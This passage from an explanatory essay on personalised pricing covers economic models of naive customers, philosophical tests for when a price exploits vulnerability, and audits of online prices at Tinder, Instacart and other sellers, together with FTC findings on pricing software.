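which gives a fee of 2α. If half the customers are naive and the bank can't tell who they are, everyone pays $1 per overdraft. If it can tell, sophisticated customers get free overdrafts and naive customers pay $2 each.

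The table shows what happens when half the customers are naive. A negative account fee is a bonus for opening an account.

| | Sophisticated customers' account and overdraft fees | Their surplus | Naive customers' account and overdraft fees | Their surplus | Average total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, one offer | $3.50 and $1 | $0 | $3.50 and $1 | −$2 | $4.50 |
| Monopoly, separate offers | $5 and $0 | $0 | $3 and $2 | −$4 | $4 |
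| Competition, one offer | −$2 and $1 | $5.50 | −$2 and $1 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Competition, separate offers | $0 and $0 | $5 | −$4 and $2 | $3 | $4 |

Total surplus falls because the value lost from deterred overdrafts grows faster than the fee. Doubling the fee from $1 to $2 raises this loss from $0.50 to $2 per customer. Abolishing the fee for half the customers and doubling it for the rest therefore raises the average loss from $0.50 to $1 per customer.

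Competition doesn't prevent this. Banks compete on the account fee, which customers notice, not on the overdraft charges that naive customers don't expect to pay. When banks make everyone the same offer, profits from naive customers pay for everyone's $2 bonus. When they make each group a separate offer, sophisticated customers lose the bonus. Naive customers get a bonus that is $2 bigger and pay $1 more in overdraft charges, but the higher charges also deter them from overdrafts worth $1.50 to them. Both groups end up worse off, and the banks still make no profit.

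The result would be very different if the heavy users really valued their extra overdrafts. They would then be willing to pay $11 for an account with free overdrafts, and a monopolist that could identify them would offer one. Overdrafts would be free for everyone and total surplus would be as high as possible. Naive customers, however, would refuse the $11 account because they don't expect to overdraw so much. A bank that simply tested different offers would therefore learn to charge them through the overdraft fee, even if nobody at the bank had thought about naivety.

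Discrimination by naivety can also raise total surplus. Heidhues and Kőszegi consider mobile phone plans with high charges for extra minutes. Sophisticated customers avoid the charges by giving up calls they want to make, which is wasteful because the calls cost the network nothing. Naive customers intend to do the same but lose track of their minutes. If the network can tell the two groups apart perfectly, it gives sophisticated customers all the minutes they want and keeps the high charges only for naive ones, who make all their calls anyway. This maximises total surplus, although a monopolist takes even more from its naive customers than before.

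In another case, car dealers sell worthless rust-proofing. Sophisticated customers always decline it, so a dealer has no reason not to offer it to everyone, even without knowing who is naive. Better data about customers therefore does not change total surplus.

Some naive customers can gain from separate offers in a competitive market, because they no longer subsidise sophisticated ones. But in these models, discrimination by naivety never helps some people without hurting others. Total surplus is also a poor test of exploitation because, as in the phone example, it can rise while naive customers pay more for their mistakes.

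In these models every firm has the same information, but in Johnen (2015) each firm learns which of its own customers are naive from their behaviour. A firm needs a large customer base to profit from this knowledge, which gives firms a reason to compete less fiercely on price. Sharing the information with all firms raises consumer surplus in the model, so keeping data from rivals can make exploitation more profitable.

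Heidhues and Kőszegi concede that direct evidence of firms discriminating by naivety is limited, though studies of American mortgage advertising and credit card offers are consistent with the practice. They argue that firms have a strong incentive to discriminate this way and that the data needed to do it are increasingly available.

### Telling a mistake from a taste

Bar-Gill proposes two remedies. A regulator could cap each buyer's price at what the product is really worth to them, which for Dan would be 60. Or it could make the seller tell Dan how much he is likely to benefit, so that he would refuse to pay more than 60.

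In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) expect algorithms that vary prices and products to be generally good for informed, rational consumers and often harmful to others. Earlier work on harmful algorithms mostly concerned race and sex, and they want regulators to consider lack of information and errors of judgement too. They propose greater transparency, as well as limits, written into the pricing code, on how much worse uninformed or biased buyers may fare than informed, rational ones. They think shopping assistants that work for consumers would help, but not enough, because sellers have too many advantages.

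The main objection is that nobody can observe the 60. Dan's behaviour at the checkout shows only that he would pay 100. The seller has little reason to work out how much of that is a mistake, as Bar-Gill admits, and may not be able to. A regulator would find it harder still, and might mistake a taste it doesn't share for an error. Someone who rarely visits their expensive gym, for example, may enjoy the status of membership or like knowing that they could go.

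The objection holds for many purchases, but researchers can identify some errors without judging anyone's tastes, by comparing what customers expected to do or pay with what they did or paid.

A customer may, for example, take out a subscription or an insurance policy intending to look for a better deal when it ends, then forget and let it renew at a higher price. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite a 2014 study of compulsory car insurance in Hungary, which found that drivers passed up substantial savings and estimated that the main reason they did not switch was that they never thought about it. A driver who meant to compare prices but forgot has made a mistake, unlike one who stays with an insurer out of loyalty, and we can identify that mistake without judging the value of car insurance.

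Buyers can also misread fees. In the credit card example, the customer expects to pay $50 but pays $100, so the error is $50, whatever the card is worth to them.

Customers can also know the fee and still be wrong about how often they will pay it. According to a 2008 report by the Office of Fair Trading, then a UK consumer regulator, most people who used overdrafts had not expected to, even though most of those who paid overdraft charges had heard of them beforehand. Research similarly suggests that mobile phone customers lose track of their usage and underestimate how much it varies.

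Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a way to measure such errors. Before people sign up, a researcher can find the smallest cut in the monthly fee that would make them accept a slightly higher overdraft fee. If they need 20 cents off the monthly fee to accept an extra 10 cents per overdraft, they expect to make about two overdrafts a month. If their accounts later show four a month, they underestimated their use.

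A customer's choice between contracts can also show that they are mistaken. In the bank example, a naive customer with a separate offer from a monopolist pays $3 for the account and $4 for two unplanned overdrafts. The same customer would refuse an account with unlimited free overdrafts for $6, because they think it is worth only $5. They therefore pay $7 for less than they could have had for $6, which is hard to explain as a preference.

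A bad outcome does not prove that the buyer made a mistake. Someone who insures a house that never burns down was not wrong to insure it, and one month of unexpected charges could be bad luck. But if customers' forecasts were sound, those who used more than they expected would be roughly balanced by those who used less. Luck is therefore a poor explanation when a recognisable group in a seller's records keeps paying more than its members expected.

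This sort of evidence suits a limit on differences between groups better than a personal price cap. A regulator has to know what the product is worth to Dan to cap his price at 60, but it needs to know only who understood a fee to compare what those customers paid with what others paid. That is still hard to establish, and the two groups may differ in other ways. *Algorithmic Harm* (Bar-Gill and Sunstein, 2026), a reply to critics of their later book, discusses doubts about whether their preferred approaches are feasible, along with the costs of forbidding personalisation.

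Asking customers for permission to use their data is easier, but Heidhues and Kőszegi report from work in progress that it does not help in their model. Naive customers don't realise that the firm will use the information against them, so they agree too readily.

Some mistakes are harder to prove than others. A regulator can tell from records that a customer misjudged a fee, but not that they misjudged how much they would enjoy a holiday. False beliefs about facts fall in between. For example, a regulator can establish that a shopper misunderstood "organic" on a label, but not how much less the shopper would have paid if they had understood it.

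A borrower with self-control problems may plan to repay a loan quickly and later prefer to put it off. Heidhues and Kőszegi judge the borrower's welfare by the original plan, as economists often do, but this favours the borrower's preferences at signing over their preferences when repayment is due. Either way, the borrower wrongly predicted when they would repay, but how much the delay harmed them depends on which preferences count.

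Someone who needs a taxi to the hospital may know exactly what the ride is worth and what it will cost, so a test for mistakes would find nothing wrong with the price.

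## What makes a price exploit vulnerability

A taxi firm can overcharge a passenger on the way to hospital even if the passenger has made no mistake about the ride. The complaint in that case is that the firm profits from the passenger's vulnerability, a trait or circumstance that makes a person less able than others to protect their own interests when buying something.

### Where vulnerability comes from

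Some sources of vulnerability, such as dementia or poor literacy, last for years and can leave a person permanently unable to compare offers. Others, such as grief, panic and stress, are temporary. Someone who is usually good at comparing prices may struggle to do so while arranging a funeral. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021) cites a marketing firm that found women felt less attractive on Monday mornings and recommended advertising beauty products to them then.

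Financial distress usually lowers what a person can pay, so it may lower their personalised price. But it can also leave them unable to wait for a better deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a tourist who has been burgled and needs cash immediately. Her phone might fetch $1,000 if she could wait, but the only buyer she can find will pay at most $200.

Urgent need raises willingness to pay without impairing anyone's judgement, as with the hospital passenger. A lack of alternatives weakens the bargaining position of buyers who are neither confused nor in a hurry, such as Staples' customers who had no rival shop nearby. The remedies also differ, because clearer information may help a confused buyer but does not help someone who has only one seller.

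*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) argues that sellers can also be a source of vulnerability. It calls this digital vulnerability, a "universal state of defencelessness". An online seller can test different messages and page designs on its customers and build a persuasion profile of each customer, an estimate of what kinds of influence work best on that person. One customer may respond to hearing what friends have bought, another to a prominent button. The seller can therefore find a weakness even in someone who isn't ill, in debt or facing an emergency.

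Helberger and colleagues also distinguish potential vulnerabilities from those that have materialised. On their account, a firm that holds persuasion profiles makes its customers potentially vulnerable to manipulation, even if it never uses the profiles.

### If everyone is vulnerable

Critics of universal vulnerability object that the category is too broad to protect any particular group. Helberger and colleagues quote the political theorist Alyson Cole, who argues that it obscures the needs of specific groups. For example, a regulator that regards all shoppers as vulnerable has no obvious reason to prioritise those with dementia.

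They reply that anyone can be open to manipulation, but not equally so. A person who understands how websites steer customers runs a lower risk than one who does not. The law could therefore protect everyone from some practices and give certain groups more protection. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) takes this approach.

*A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law* (Brenncke, 2023) argues for leaving vulnerability out of the definition of exploitation. If everyone is always vulnerable, vulnerability cannot help to separate exploitative practices from acceptable ones. A narrow definition of vulnerability, based on age or illness, leaves out people whom the law already protects. EU law, for example, lets any consumer reclaim an extra charge that a trader added through a pre-ticked box.

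The concept of digital vulnerability explains well why a seller's data can endanger anybody, but it cannot distinguish a fair price from an unfair one. Whether a price is fair depends on how the seller uses its advantage. A seller that knows more than its customers might use that knowledge to offer a student discount or to charge a grieving person more.

### Unfair gain from a deal that helps both sides

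A desperate buyer who pays a high price is usually better off than without the sale. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in 1996 that such a deal can still be exploitative. A hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water gains from the purchase, because he might die without it. But he does worse than he would in a fair deal, and the seller gains the difference.

A fair price can't just be one that divides the gains equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that the hiker values survival at $1 million. At a price of $1,000, the hiker keeps 99.9% of the gains, so an equal-split rule would imply that the hiker is exploiting the seller. Consumer surplus is a poor guide for the same reason, since it can be very large when buyers are most desperate.

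Wertheimer's answer is the price the water would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes advantage of the other's ignorance or distress. John Locke proposed something similar in 1695. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near-famine than in Ostend, provided people could afford it, because the market price in Dunkirk was higher. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually cost £100. In modern terms, Locke accepted dynamic pricing for the corn but objected to a personalised price for the anchor.

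Whether pressure on a buyer makes a price unfair depends partly on how severe the pressure is. Someone who has forgotten their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but few people would call the seller an exploiter. They would be more likely to say that of someone who demanded $100,000 to rescue a drowning person. Many philosophers think the cause of the pressure matters too. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation depends on an earlier injustice, whereas Robert Goodin thinks it is wrong to take advantage of vulnerable people however they became vulnerable. Goodin's view is easier to apply to pricing, because a seller rarely knows whether a customer's emergency is due to injustice, bad luck or bad planning.

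Benjamin Ferguson adds that someone exploits another person only if they believe, or ought to have believed, that their gain wrongs that person. Otherwise, Ferguson argues, almost everyone would be an exploiter, because hardly any deal is perfectly fair. A firm may not know that its pricing software has learned to charge bereaved people more, but if it could have checked and did not, it arguably ought to have known.

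### Price gouging and the option of not selling

Price gouging usually means sharply raising the price of things people need in an emergency, such as generators after a hurricane. Zwolinski (2008), in *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, argues that the common moral condemnation of it is largely mistaken. He relies partly on the nonworseness claim. A trader has the right to sell no generators at all. Selling them at a high price is better for the victims, who agree to the deal and gain from it, so on this argument it can't be morally worse than not selling.

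*Price Gouging*, by Giberson, recounts an exchange between Zwolinski and the philosopher Jeremy Snyder. Snyder accepts that higher prices ration scarce goods efficiently, but objects that they prevent the poorest people from buying essentials, which fails to respect them. He proposes that merchants limit price increases and the amount each customer can buy. Zwolinski (2009) answered that these limits would be less just than market prices and, unlike high prices, would not attract new supplies. Snyder (2009), in *Efficiency, Equity, and Price Gouging*, replied that efficiency matters only as a means of getting everyone enough of the essentials.

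Neither side's argument transfers easily to personalised prices. A high price for all generators encourages suppliers to bring more of them, but rivals can't respond to a surcharge on one desperate customer that nobody else can see. The nonworseness claim also assumes that the alternative is no sale, whereas an online shop would usually have sold to the same customer at its ordinary price. Snyder's objection is weaker too, because a trader who charged poor people less could keep them in the market. Locke's objection still applies, which is that the ship's captain gets the anchor but pays more for it because his ship is in distress.

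Even if a price is wrong, banning it may not help. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* argues that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing to do more good. A ban harms the buyer if the seller responds by refusing to sell. But Wertheimer pointed out that a monopolist who cannot charge an exorbitant price may offer a reasonable one. An online seller whose marginal cost is close to zero is more likely to lower the price than to refuse to sell.

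### Consent and hidden influence

A buyer who sees a price and pays it has apparently consented to it. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that consent is probably valid in many standard cases of exploitation, and that these cases are not wrong if valid consent makes a deal permissible. But buyers who face personalised prices seldom know how the seller set them.

In an influential 2019 account of online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Concealment is central to their account and distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, where the person can see what is happening.

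This account does not fit a visible price well. A passenger who sees a £60 fare knows what the ride will cost, and only the reason for the price is hidden. Brenncke's theory of exploitation, which also rests on autonomy, covers only practices that would not influence a perfectly rational buyer, such as a pre-ticked box. A higher price would influence such a buyer. Theories of manipulation therefore apply better to misleading presentation than to a plain surcharge. Brenncke gives the example of a hotel that advertises a room at €120 and adds compulsory cleaning and internet fees at the end of a long booking process.

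### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for whether a price exploits vulnerability. The tests rest on different premises, and a price can pass one and fail another.

Under the cause test, a price is exploitative if the buyer's impairment or need explains why it is higher. The premises are that sellers may charge more to people who are richer or like the product more, but may not profit from impaired judgement or serious need. The test is close to Goodin's view. It can apply even if the seller has no personal data, because a whole town's need can raise a price. The test is hard to apply because somebody has to draw a line between the person who forgot their lunch and the person who is drowning, and the seller may know only that a customer will pay.

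The reference-price test compares the price a buyer is offered with the price the same buyer would have been offered if the seller had not used the data that reveal vulnerability. It assumes the seller is entitled to this reference price and anything above it is a gain from vulnerability. In Locke's example, the reference price is £100. Somebody must still decide which data reveal vulnerability. A monopolist's reference price may also be far above Wertheimer's fair price, which assumes competition.

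A price fails the disclosure test if the buyer would refuse to pay it after learning how the seller set it. The test assumes that agreeing to a price justifies it only if the buyer knows the facts that matter to the decision, and that a seller whose customers would leave if they knew those facts is relying on their ignorance. Its weakness is that desperate buyers would pay even if they knew how the price was set, so a price that exploits them can pass.

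A stricter version would require buyers to accept the price as fair. That requirement resembles the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's idea that we disrespect people when we treat them in ways we would be ashamed to justify to them. But most people in the Dutch survey objected to online price discrimination in general, so the stricter version might rule out many harmless discounts. The verdicts below are based on the version in which the buyer either pays or refuses.

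The uniform-price test defines exploitation as leaving a buyer worse off than a uniform price would, on the premise that a uniform price does not single out anyone's weakness. The test has to count what the product is worth to the buyer, because a low price can harm someone by tempting them into a mistaken purchase. It is hard to apply to a firm that has always personalised its prices, because nobody has observed what its uniform price would be.

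A rule that permitted only personalised discounts would be a simple version of the uniform-price test. The European consumer organisation BEUC called for a ban on personalised pricing in 2023. Esposito, in *Investigating Digital Vulnerability with Theories of Harms*, criticised the ban as too blunt, because a personalised discount can attract buyers who would not pay the usual price. In March 2026, BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* proposed an exception for price reductions. However, a seller could get around such a rule by raising its list price and then giving most customers a discount.

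A customer's reference price can be higher or lower than the uniform price. Suppose a seller's uniform price would be £80. Using only its ordinary data, it would offer a pensioner £50, but it also knows that she struggles to compare prices, so it charges her £70. She pays £10 less than the uniform price but £20 more than her reference price. A richer customer, whom the seller charges £100 based only on his past purchases, pays his reference price, which is £20 more than the uniform price.

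### Six hard cases

The table applies the four tests to six cases. A price that fails a test is exploitative according to that test.

| Case | Cause test | Reference-price test | Disclosure test | Uniform-price test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students get a discount and others pay full price | Passes | Passes | Passes | Full price sometimes fails |
| A ride costs more if the passenger's phone battery is low | Fails if the need is serious | Fails | Depends on the alternatives | Fails |
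| An airline raises a fare because the traveller is bereaved | Fails | Fails | Passes if the traveller must fly | Fails |
| An essential medicine has one high price for everyone | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| An insurer charges a loyal elderly customer more | Depends on why she stays | Depends on which data count | Fails if she would switch | Fails |
| A shop charges a wealthy but careless buyer more | Passes | Depends on which data count | Fails if he would look elsewhere | Fails |

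The student discount can leave other buyers worse off than a uniform price would. Suppose that a product costs £30 to supply and that there are two students willing to pay £60 for every non-student willing to pay £100. The most profitable uniform price is £60. Once the seller can identify students, it keeps their price at £60 and raises everyone else's to £100, so the students gain nothing and the others pay £40 more. It would be odd to call this exploitation of vulnerability, since the people who lose are not vulnerable. The uniform-price test measures who loses from personalised pricing, not whether the price exploits their vulnerability.

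The case of the dying phone comes from an interview that Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, gave to the American broadcaster NPR in 2016. WAMC's *This Is Your Brain on Uber* (2016) reports his finding that people were more likely to accept surge prices, the higher fares Uber charges when demand is high, if their phones were almost out of battery. The app read the battery level to know when to switch to power-saving mode. Business Insider's *You're more likely to order a pricey Uber ride* explains that these riders could not risk waiting 10 or 15 minutes for the surge to end. But Chen denied that Uber used the information to raise prices, saying "we absolutely don't use that". He described only how riders responded to surge prices, so the case in the table is hypothetical.

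If a firm did charge these riders more, some would need the ride more seriously than others. Someone standing outside their office with a dying phone is like the person who forgot their lunch, while someone stranded alone at night is closer to the drowning person. The firm could not tell them apart by battery level. Disclosure would help only riders who had another way home or enough charge left to try a rival app.

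The case of the bereaved traveller shows most clearly why disclosure is not enough. A traveller who learned that the airline had raised the fare because of a death in the family might be furious but would still need to reach the funeral. An ordinary last-minute fare is harder to judge. The airline charges everyone who books at that moment the same fare and does not know about the death, so the fare passes every test except perhaps the cause test. It may be high partly because people who book late tend to need to travel.

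Only the cause test can identify a problem with the medicine, because the seller uses no personal data and charges everyone the same. Patients would pay even if they knew the company had set the price according to their need. The economics paper *Price gouging* (2025) associates gouging with prices well above marginal cost for things people need, which can strain low-income buyers and give sellers windfall profits. It suggests the same reasoning could apply to essential medical products. If so, a price can exploit need without being personalised, and a rule about personal data would not prevent it. If the company charged the sickest patients more, the price would also fail the reference-price and uniform-price tests.

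The elderly customer and the careless buyer are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose both have renewed the same insurance for 12 years without looking at a rival's price. The elderly customer finds comparison websites bewildering, while the careless buyer could use them easily but doesn't bother. The cause test treats them differently, as most people probably would. But their records look identical to the insurer, so its software charges them the same price. To tell them apart, the insurer would need to know about the elderly customer's health or confidence online, which she may not want to share.

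The insurer could instead treat a failure to compare prices as a sign of vulnerability and stop using it to raise anyone's price. This would protect a customer with an impairment without requiring her to prove it. It would also cover customers who don't need protection, and the insurer might cut its discounts for new customers to recover the lost profit. These drawbacks seem less serious than leaving the impaired customer unprotected or collecting data about her health. The reference-price test is therefore easier for a seller to apply than the cause test, but it still requires judging which of the reasons customers pay more a seller may not use to set prices.

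## How often online prices are personalised

Shoppers can't see the prices offered to other people or the data behind them, so someone who suspects that a seller is charging them more because they are desperate has little chance of proving it alone. Researchers have tried to find out how common personalised prices are through audits, in which they send many shoppers to the same site and compare the prices shown, and by reading what sellers and their software suppliers have written about their tools.

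### How an audit works

To test whether an online shop charges more for a kettle when the customer uses an expensive phone, researchers can set up accounts that differ only in the phone and open the same product page at the same moment. Because the requests are simultaneous, dynamic pricing can't explain a difference in price. Using the same branch, kettle model and delivery address for every account rules out differences in stock, local costs and shipping.

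Random price tests are harder to rule out. If a shop shows £20 to a random half of its visitors and £22 to the rest, two people with different phones will often see different prices, and researchers could easily mistake this for pricing by phone. They therefore need many accounts for each type of phone. With 20 accounts of each type, a random test would show £22 to about 10 in each group. If 18 of the expensive phones and two of the cheap ones get £22, chance is a very poor explanation, but a split of 12 to eight could easily be luck.

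The researchers also have to choose between invented accounts and real shoppers. Invented accounts are easy to match but have no purchase history, so researchers can't use them to detect prices based on past spending. Real shoppers have purchase histories but differ in many other ways, and the researchers can test only the traits they thought to ask about.

Both methods miss some prices. A coupon emailed to one customer doesn't change the price on the product page. Apps can also use data that a website may not have, such as a phone's exact location. *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (Hepner, 2026) reports that in 2022 seven Californian district attorneys sued the retailer Target, alleging that its app raised prices, in some cases by $100, once a customer came within the perimeter of a store. Target settled before a court ruled. If the allegation was true, researchers who checked the app from home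 would not have seen the increases.

An audit that finds no differences therefore clears only the traits, products and channels that it covered.

### Early audits and the Commission's study

Computer scientists began to audit online shops in the early 2010s. Jakub Mikians and colleagues presented *Detecting Price and Search Discrimination on the Internet* in 2012, and Aniko Hannak and colleagues followed with *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* in 2014. According to Consumers International's *A Consumer Investigation into Personalised Pricing* (2022), Hannak's team found evidence of personalisation in nine of the 16 American cases it examined, though the form varied widely.

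European authorities that looked for personalised pricing online mostly found none (OECD, 2018). The UK's Office of Fair Trading thought it was technically possible but found no British firm doing it online in 2012. In 2014 two French authorities found no prices based on a visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and roughly where it is. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority repeated and widened the British check in 2017 and got the same result.

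In the European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018), mystery shoppers visited 160 sites in eight countries, each selling televisions, sports shoes, hotel rooms or airline tickets. They compared what a site displayed when it could observe something about the shopper with what it displayed when it could not.

The shoppers found that 61% of the sites personalised their rankings, which means they listed the same products in a different order for different people. The share was 92% for sites selling airline tickets, 76% for hotel rooms, 41% for sports shoes and 36% for televisions. The sites based the order either on how the shopper reached the page, such as through a price comparison site or on a mobile phone, or on the shopper's past clicks and visits.

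Prices differed in only 6% of the comparisons between identical products, and the median gap was below 1.6%, or less than €3.20 on a €200 hotel room. The Commission found no evidence of consistent and systematic personalised pricing in these markets.

It also urged caution about the price results, because sellers' algorithms often mix dynamic and discriminatory pricing and are hard to detect from outside. The 6% figure could be too high, because some of it may reflect ordinary changes in fares and room rates between visits, or too low, because the shoppers may have missed prices that depended on data they did not vary. The study is good evidence that sites used personal data to rank products, but weak evidence that a few used it to set prices.

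*Personalised Pricing in German E-Commerce*, a study by the German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale Brandenburg, found a similar result. The association tracked prices at 16 online retailers, along with Amazon and the outside sellers on its marketplace, over two periods, varying the customer's device and location. The great majority of the retailers showed everyone the same price. Two set prices by location, and prices on Amazon and its marketplace differed by device. These prices depend on data about the buyer, but device and location are only rough guides to what someone is willing to pay.

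### Tinder's prices by age

An audit of a single company can examine its prices in more detail. Between May and September 2021, Consumers International and the Mozilla Foundation extended CHOICE's Australian test of Tinder to six countries. They recruited 96 mystery shoppers in each country except South Korea, which had 48. A third of the shoppers were aged 18 to 29, a third 30 to 49 and a third 50 or over. Each signed up to the app, gave their details and sent back a screenshot of the price of one month of Tinder Plus. The table gives the results in US dollars.

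| Country | Average price, ages 18–29 | Average price, ages 30–49 | Average price, ages 50+ | Number of different prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | $11.17 | $17.73 | $17.32 | 25 |
| United States | $11.91 | $16.96 | $15.94 | 9 |
| Netherlands | $9.98 | $20.08 | $19.41 | 31 |
| South Korea | $9.03 | $18.11 | $18.85 | 26 |
| India | $5.03 | $9.47 | $9.73 | 19 |
| Brazil | $3.44 | $3.52 | $3.49 | 2 |

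Consumers International reports that people aged 30 to 49 paid 65.3% more on average than younger people. This figure is the simple average of the gaps in six countries, including Brazil, where the gap was close to zero. The average gap in the other five countries was about 78%.

This is strong evidence that Tinder based its prices on personal data. Tinder asks for a user's age at sign-up, and a random price test would have produced roughly the same average price in every age group. The over-50s paid about as much as people in their thirties and forties, so Tinder seems to have raised the price at around 30 rather than steadily with age.

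Age leaves much of the variation unexplained. Six young heterosexual women in South Korean cities saw prices between $5.59 and $22.36. Neither gender nor sexuality had a statistically significant effect, and people in cities saw higher prices than people elsewhere in some countries but lower prices in others. Consumers International suspects that the algorithm used further data. That is possible, but random price tests would also give similar people different prices, and some prices may have changed between sign-ups during the months of fieldwork.

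Tinder called the report "deeply flawed", according to The New Daily (2022), but Tinder also said it would stop charging older users more, according to 9to5Mac. Prices still varied soon afterwards, when CHOICE staff did their own quick check and saw monthly prices for Tinder Plus ranging from $9.99 to $28.99.

### Random prices at Instacart

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a study of Instacart, controlled for time and place more tightly. Groundwork worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union to run five tests in September 2025, each at a different Safeway or Target store. In four of them, researchers guided volunteers on a video call as they selected the same store on Instacart and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. The volunteers sent in screenshots and bought nothing. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 supplied complete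 and correct data.

The fifth test took place in a conference room in Washington, DC, about a mile from the store. The researchers used data from 14 people in that session, who sat close together yet got results just like those of the volunteers scattered across the country. The shopper's own location is therefore unlikely to explain the differences.

Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items, and as many as five for some. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Where an item's price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. Basket totals varied by about 7%, partly because about a quarter of the items had a single price and partly because a shopper with an expensive basket could still get the lowest price on a few items.

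At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every volunteer belonged to one of seven groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. About a quarter of the volunteers saw the lowest total, $81.24, and 5% saw the highest, $86.78.

Such groups could be customer segments or the randomly assigned arms of an experiment. To find out which, the researchers asked the volunteers about their age, race, gender and income and, in the Target tests, how often they used Instacart. They then compared average prices between groups and ran regressions, which estimate the effect of one trait while holding the others constant. None of the traits made a statistically meaningful difference to the prices.

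This is what random tests would produce. Instacart says it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and store, and that neither it nor its retail partners used personal data to set item prices. Assignment by category would explain why one volunteer with the cheapest basket overall saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

The researchers' result can't rule out personalisation. With 193 people spread over five tests, they could have missed a small effect of income or age, and Instacart holds data that they never collected. Gardner and Gedye (2026), in *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation to a United Nations working group, point out that patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary Eversight mention purchase history, age, gender, household size and income. Instacart told them that the patents use overly broad language to keep its options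 open. The patents are evidence of what the company could do, but the basket data suggest that in September 2025 it was running random tests.

The distinction between random price tests and personalised prices matters to vulnerable consumers. A random test gives a desperate shopper the same chance of a low price as anybody else, whereas a price based on personal data can single that shopper out. Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, thinks the distinction makes no difference to consumers who see their neighbours pay less, though.

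The study's best-known figure is also its weakest. Groundwork Collaborative multiplied the 7% variation by $17,424, Instacart's estimate of what a family of four spends on groceries in a year, and warned that the variation could cost a family about $1,200 a year. Instacart called this "completely wrong" because it extrapolates from short tests of one basket to a whole year. The objection is fair, because a family would lose that much only if it kept getting expensive baskets instead of cheap ones all year, which is improbable if Instacart draws the groups at random and changes them.

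Some of the campaigners' other criticisms also go too far. Instacart said that most customers see the standard price, and Gardner and Gedye reply that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. Both statements can be true, because the standard price isn't necessarily the lowest. The 92% figure also comes from a single Safeway in Seattle. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% of the volunteers saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart.

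Instacart announced the end of the tests on 22 December 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). It still offers personalised coupons and discounts, which it considers fundamentally different from surveillance pricing because they lower what a customer pays. It also told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide who gets a discount. Comparing baskets is therefore least likely to reveal the part of Instacart's pricing that does use personal data.

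The screenshots did show different discounts at one Washington Safeway. All the volunteers there saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. They would all have paid the same, but some would have thought they were getting a better deal.

### What pricing software can do

Regulators can demand documents that researchers never see. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing software and advice to describe their products. FTC staff (2025) published early findings the following January, based on documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics.

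Some of the tools set prices, some sort customers into segments, and some decide which products a customer sees first. They can combine data from a website, an app and a shop into one profile. Some update prices once a month and others every minute.

The staff gave examples of these abilities. A pharmacy could infer that its regular customers will buy over-the-counter medicines anyway, and send discount codes only to occasional buyers. A shop could infer from an order of infant formula with fast delivery that the customer is a rushed parent who cares less about price. A car dealer could use a showroom touchscreen to identify first-time buyers, who may know less about their options, and promote particular loans to them.

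All of these examples are hypothetical. The FTC has to protect companies' trade secrets, so its staff described what the tools make possible and did not name any seller that had used them this way. They reported that the suppliers had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, online casinos and sports betting firms. That figure covers clients whether or not they personalise prices. Some sell only to other businesses, and a grocer might use the software to set one price for eggs across a group of stores. Some suppliers disputed that their tools set individual prices.

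Several suppliers told the FTC that their products raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, and several claimed that they raised profit margins by 1% to 4%. These are suppliers' claims about their own products, and they do not separate the effect of personalised pricing from that of automated pricing in general.

The FTC's leaders disagreed about what the findings meant. Lina Khan, then its chair, said in the FTC press release that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the staff had published "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". The documents may have justified "frequently", but the published material supports Ferguson, because it shows that tailored pricing is possible but not how often anyone uses it.

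Hedges's testimony to the US Senate in August 2026 added similar evidence. He counted 3,143 American patent applications that 23 large companies filed between 2015 and 2025 on collecting consumer data, predicting demand, setting prices and targeting discounts. Filings on collecting and analysing data outnumbered those on setting prices by about ten to one, so fewer than 300 can have been about setting prices. He also listed at least seven purchases of pricing and data firms for more than $4 billion in total, though Walmart's takeover of the online shop Jet.com accounted for $3.3 billion. He treated these figures as signs of intent and accepted that the scale of the practice was hard to assess from outside. The only recent price comparison he cited was the inconclusive Uber and Lyft test.

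At the same hearing, Hepner called surveillance pricing "near-ubiquitous". His evidence consists largely of lawsuits, the FTC's hypothetical examples and the features of commercial software, such as a Google advertising tool that lets sellers target offers by estimated household income. None of this measures how many prices are personalised.

### Rare or hidden

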